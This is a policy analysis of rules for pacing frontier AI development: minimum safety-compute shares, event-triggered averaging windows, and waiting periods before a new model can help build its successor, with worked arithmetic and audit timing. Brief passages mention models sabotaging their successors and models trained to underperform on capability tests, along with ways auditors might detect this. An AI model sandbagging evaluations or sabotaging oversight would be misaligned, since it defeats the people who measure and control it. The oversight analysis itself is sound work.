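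A ban on borrowing would be awkward for developers, especially when hardware failed before they had saved any safety work. It could also delay urgent training, perhaps including training meant to fix a dangerous fault. And it would still permit the sprint after early safety work unless the rule also capped savings, made them expire and set a monthly minimum. A small allowance for outages, perhaps a week of required safety work repayable within a month, would handle most accidents without letting a developer run up much debt.

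For a developer close to a decisive capability, the ban seems the best of the three because it doesn't depend on punishing the company afterwards. A halt could serve as a backup if the developer fell into debt anyway, and large fines would suit false records, which undermine every other part of the rule. At today's pace, a less cautious drafter could reasonably let developers borrow for a month or two, with a charge. But a developer that never owes any safety work may still have done all of it on older models, without testing the model it is about to use to build the next one.

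## Compare calendar windows with rules tied to models and capabilities

A developer can meet every calendar deadline without testing its newest model, because the deadlines are not tied to what it is building. To create that tie, a drafter can end the averaging window at an event instead of on a fixed date, such as when the developer finishes a new model, when its training compute has grown by a set factor, or when one of its models reaches a set capability score.

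### Windows that shorten by themselves

Suppose a window closes each time training compute has grown k-fold since the last closing. If compute grows g-fold in a year, then:

window in months = 12 × log k ÷ log g

Developers' safety policies usually measure effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. A developer that gets the same performance from half the chips has doubled its effective compute. If training compute quadruples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient (rates invented for the example), effective compute grows twelvefold, and a fourfold rise takes 6.7 months. If automated research raised the yearly efficiency gain to thirtyfold, a fourfold rise would take 3.5 months. A window tied to that rise would shorten without anyone forecasting the progress multiplier.

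Tying windows to progress shrinks the worst gap in safety work in the accelerating year, when the pace of progress doubles every quarter. Suppose a window closes after every six months' worth of progress at the old pace. The first window then lasts 4.5 months, the second lasts 2.25, and by the last quarter each lasts about 23 days. If compute is flat, the floor is 20 percent and at most half the developer's compute is available for safety, the worst gap contains 7.8 months of old-pace progress, even if the developer joins gaps in two neighboring windows. Under an annual window, the worst gap contained 38.4 months.

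A window that runs from one finished model to the next is easier to administer, but it doesn't limit how far a developer can advance before the window closes. During Anthropic's two-month burst of progress before Claude Mythos Preview, a window tied to new models would have closed once, at the end, while one tied to each doubling in time horizon would have closed twice.

Unlike a fixed date such as December 31, a deadline tied to finishing a model can be postponed by the developer. The rule works as intended if the developer postpones because its safety work is behind, but it fails if the developer keeps using the unfinished model in the meantime.

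### Fourfold compute or a few months

Developers have used timing rules tied to models before, but to schedule tests rather than to measure the share of effort spent on safety. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies and finds that nine cover how often to evaluate models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

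Several policies scheduled tests by both growth in compute and elapsed time. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests after every sixfold rise and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The Korean company Naver planned to run evaluations every quarter, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests after a twofold rise in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough.

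Companies have since changed or dropped several of these numbers. Anthropic's 2024 revision kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three months with six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI dropped its twofold trigger in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's later versions appear to have replaced its sixfold trigger with a looser commitment to test regularly. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording may have changed again since METR's comparison in December 2025.

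The policies are good evidence that developers can work with an event clock, at least for testing. They are weaker evidence that developers will keep to it when it becomes inconvenient, because each company measured its own effective compute and could rewrite the trigger. A fourfold rise in effective compute also has no fixed effect on safety. The next one might add little, or it might produce a model that can do most of a researcher's job.

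### A quarter of compute by 205 points

A capability score comes closer to what a safety rule is meant to address. One candidate is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a combined benchmark score. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, November 2026) called for developers to give a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205, and more as capabilities rise further.

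The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power. By ptd's reading of two industry sources, safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs at the lower bound, and 25 percent is the midpoint of that range.

ptd derives the figure of 205 by comparing damage. ptd estimates that the worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, cost $700 billion and that the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, cost roughly $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. A five-point rise used to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, and ptd assumes that it also doubles the danger. On these figures, Chernobyl cost 117 to 233 times as much as the hack, which is 6.9 to 7.9 doublings, or 34 to 39 points. AI would therefore become as dangerous as nuclear power at a score between 203 and 208.

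ptd calls the doubling assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result depends on it almost entirely. If five points tripled the danger, the threshold would be between 191 and 194. If danger doubled only every ten points, it would be between 238 and 248. The damage from one hack also depends on what the attackers chose to steal from, and a plant's construction budget is a poor guide to how a company should divide its chips.

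The more serious problem is that 205 may be too late. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI outperforms top experts at almost everything at about 210, according to ptd. ptd admits that asking for 25 percent just before then "seems like a bad joke" next to stricter plans. But companies might agree to it, which would set a precedent for something stronger.

The record of 174 that Bogaart and colleagues reported is 31 points below 205. If five points still equal one doubling and doublings keep taking 3.6 months, models will reach 205 around September 2028 and 210 less than four months later. A developer that gave safety 25 percent of its compute only between 205 and 210 would contribute less than one month's worth of its total compute. The AI Futures Project's median date for the expert-level system is July 2027. To meet that date, models would have to gain 36 points in eight months, and at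 a steady rate they would go from 205 to 210 in about five weeks.

The proposal also has no averaging window. A company could give safety 25 percent on the day its model reaches 205 and argue that it has kept its promise.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period is a required delay between finishing a model and using it to help build the next one. It has become the main alternative to a minimum share since Anthropic's chief executive proposed one in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists it among five principles for legislation, under the heading of a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The period would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" and would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, though a qualified agency could increase it substantially.

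Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. Developers have used models for years to write data-filtering code or speed up calculations on their chips, and nobody found this alarming. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. A waiting period is meant to separate the two without classifying every use of AI in research.

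Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on future models' capabilities "for the first 14 days after training". Anthropic is also delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while its other research continues.

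The nine-month rule that the AI Futures Project suggested in August is much stricter. In December 2026, it would limit AI research to models that finished training by early March. The group would prefer exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them. It expects companies to release models to the public before using them for their own AI research, which would give society more time to respond.

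When progress speeds up, a fixed averaging window becomes looser because more progress fits inside it, while a fixed waiting period becomes stricter because a 60-day-old model is further behind the newest one. The AI Futures Project sees this tightening as a political advantage, since people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development should expect the rule to be only a small burden.

### Why 60 days becomes four months

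Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest model of rapid AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

Both delays are modest because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. But both delays are longer than the wait itself, because the weaker model slows research slightly, which delays the next model and the one after that.

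A simple calculation shows the same pattern. Suppose the pace of research depends entirely on the model that researchers use and, without a rule, doubles every three months. With a waiting period of d months, researchers always use a model that is d months old. If the pace now doubles every D months, that older model supports a pace lower by a factor of 2^(d/D), so:

D = 3 × 2^(d/D)

The table gives the solutions, along with the time the pace takes to increase eightfold once the rule has taken hold.

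| Waiting period | Pace doubles every | Eightfold increase takes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 9 months | None |
| 14 days | 3.3 months | 9.9 months | 0.9 months |
| 60 days | 4.2 months | 12.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 90 days | 4.7 months | 14 months | 5 months |
| Nine months | 7.2 months | 21.5 months | 12.5 months |

This is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, but the delays are similar. It also shows that a waiting period of any length would delay nothing if the pace of research didn't depend on the model that researchers use.

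In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days moves the median date for fully automated AI research back about two months, and the date for AI that can do almost any office job back 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait moves them back about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay produces only two or three days of delay in Lifland's modeling, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during those six weeks, so the delayed run can start with better methods.

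These estimates are generous in one respect, because Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's wording covers only significantly more capable models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will likely arrive during 2027, so a rule that took a year to pass might come too late to gain any of this time.

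The estimates also come from one model, whose results depend heavily on disputed assumptions. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI systems are slow to improve at judging whether a promising result has real value. Both versions assume that compute grows about 180 percent a year regardless of how fast AI advances. In the AI Futures Project's version, research judgment improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Lowering that to half a standard deviation for this one kind of judgment delays the expert-level system from June 2027 to February 2029. A waiting period would presumably delay a slower takeoff by less, because the newest model would have less of an advantage over the one before it. The 126-day figure is therefore one model's estimate for very fast progress.

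### Is a few months worth having?

Amodei described the waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", and argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock respond that the current proposals would not gain that much time, whether or not it would be enough. By contrast, Dean and Larsen expect their 15 percent compute cap to gain about a year.

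Häggström makes the objection with simpler arithmetic. If six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic loses the ability to stop, and no progress happens during any of the waits, six waits of 14 days gain 84 days. Häggström considers these assumptions optimistic, and Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days, which allows for research during the waits, supports that view. Häggström also objects to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same, and argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay.

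Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer period. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which requires an agreement with China, and that the best first step is to pause AI research as soon as possible.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build AI safely if they take enough care. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that care was not enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts that care is enough without arguing for it. The disagreement about 14 or 60 days is mostly about this claim. A few more months of testing per year are valuable if careful engineering can make the risk very small, but they hardly matter if researchers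 are many years from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts the waiting period but wants the public to have access to the model during it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes barring a model from helping to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Millions of users would find faults that a company's own testers miss. Without this rule, Patel expects companies to hold back their best models, because releasing them takes a lot of work that doesn't help their own research.

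One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel answers that a company that can't trust its monitoring to catch a user building a weapon shouldn't trust it to catch a model sabotaging its successor. That is a strong argument against using such a model internally, but a weaker one for releasing it. The two dangers differ, since a model that doesn't sabotage its developer's work might still help a determined criminal. Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards first, and would allow public versions that refuse to do AI research.

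### Time without work, and work without time

A waiting period guarantees time, but it doesn't require a developer to use that time for safety work. Anthropic could keep its 14-day commitment even if its safety team did no work in that time and every chip was training the next model with help from the previous one. A minimum share does require safety work, but it doesn't require any wait, so a developer could give safety 20 percent every day of the year and still let a new model write its successor's training code an hour after the new model was finished.

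A combined rule would let a developer use a new model for capability research only when the waiting period is over and the shortfall is zero. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute a month, can give at most half to safety and must meet a 20 percent floor, counted from the completion of its previous model. It finishes the new one after four months, by which time it should have done 80 units of safety work. If it then gives safety 50 units a month, 20 of those cover the current month's requirement and 30 reduce the shortfall:

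months until the shortfall is zero = shortfall ÷ 30

| Safety share before the model was finished | Shortfall at that point | Earliest use of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 units | 60 days |
| 10% | 40 units | 60 days |
| 5% | 60 units | About 60 days |
| 0% | 80 units | About 81 days |

A developer that neglected safety for four months would be delayed three extra weeks, and a delay is harder to ignore than a fine. But the developer that gave safety 5 percent would lose no time if it devoted half of its compute to safety throughout the wait. A drafter who finds that too lenient could lengthen the wait or add a monthly minimum.

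The work should also cover the new model. A developer doing the minimum would complete about 40 units of safety work in 60 days, and the rule could reserve half for tests of the new model, including tests for sabotage. Otherwise the developer could use all 40 units on last year's models. The AI Futures Project suggests a different combination, in which companies do all their safety research within a minimum share and publish the results. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide whether a new model's work elsewhere in the company was safety research.

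The combination also helps auditors, because the model stays out of use until they have confirmed that there is no shortfall. Under a calendar rule, the harm may already have happened by the time they confirm one. With resident auditors, the check takes 21 days (one week for the report and two for the audit), which fits into 60 days. With visiting auditors it takes 12 weeks, which fits into 90 days but not 60. Anthropic's 14 days are too short for either.

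### How event clocks fail

The most obvious problem is that many developers update their models continuously. Suppose a new wait starts only when a model scores at least five points higher than its predecessor, and a developer ships a one-point improvement every month. After a year, the model has gained 12 points without triggering a wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, so the fifth monthly update would start a new one.

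annawang also gives the clock a precise starting point. Developers save a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, at many stages of training, and each saved version is a checkpoint. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies those exact weights. It could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. It could keep training the same weights in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better algorithms would pile up during the delay and take effect all at once afterwards.

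The fingerprint makes renaming a model pointless, but a developer could still split capabilities across several models. A company might train one model to write code and another to plan experiments, so that neither beats the frontier on a general index but the two together do. annawang would cover a whole model family as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, though someone still has to decide which models belong to a family. Dean and Larsen argue that the job records behind their compute disclosures could also help verify waiting periods. Those records show which model each job used.

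A small violation matters more under a waiting period than under a limit on compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to count doubtful work as capability research and treat anything that uses little compute as negligible. That is sensible when the rule limits chip-hours, but under a waiting period, a researcher who asks the new model which of ten experiments to run may gain much of its advantage while using almost no compute. Auditors of a waiting period would therefore have to look at conversations as well as training runs.

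Capability scores can be too uncertain to show when a window should close. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.6 doublings, so a window that closed at every doubling might have closed three times on that one measurement or not at all. A cautious rule would use the upper end of the interval, so that greater uncertainty brings the deadline forward. This would also give developers a reason to support better tests.

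Developers could also train a model to do badly on the tests that count. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the model on AI research tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's research records for signs of it. The project would also keep some benchmarks private. None of this helps if the developer decides when to run the tests, so auditors need access to unreleased models at times they choose.

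Finally, the event may not happen for years. A window tied to pretraining loss, which hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, could have stayed open for almost three years, and a developer could have put off its safety work until the end. The 205-point proposal has the same weakness because it requires nothing below 205 points.

### Whichever comes first

The usual remedy is to add a calendar limit, as Naver did for its evaluations. The window closes when the event happens or after a set number of months, whichever comes first. This way, the window still closes if progress is slow or the score is broken, and it closes early if progress is fast. ptd's proposal could similarly require 25 percent starting when the score reaches 205 or on January 1, 2028, whichever comes first.

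In the accelerating year, a rule that closes the window after a quarter or after six months' worth of old-pace progress, whichever comes first, would produce two windows of three months, then two of six weeks, then four of about three weeks. The last four are shorter than the month developers need to absorb an outage, and too short for auditors to finish one check before the next begins. No averaging window can solve this, because the models are arriving faster than people can examine them.

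The waiting period can solve this problem if the rule says "whichever comes last" instead of "whichever comes first." A new model would then enter capability research only after 60 days have passed, the shortfall has reached zero, and the auditors have finished. If the auditors need 80 days, the model waits at least 80 days. This gives the developer good reason to give the auditors access and keep its records in order, but also a reason to press them to hurry, so the developer shouldn't choose or pay them.

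A rule this strict needs an exception for emergencies. annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that a newly trained one could counter. A public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. The exception should cover only work on that incident, because otherwise a developer behind on its safety work would have a reason to look for emergencies.
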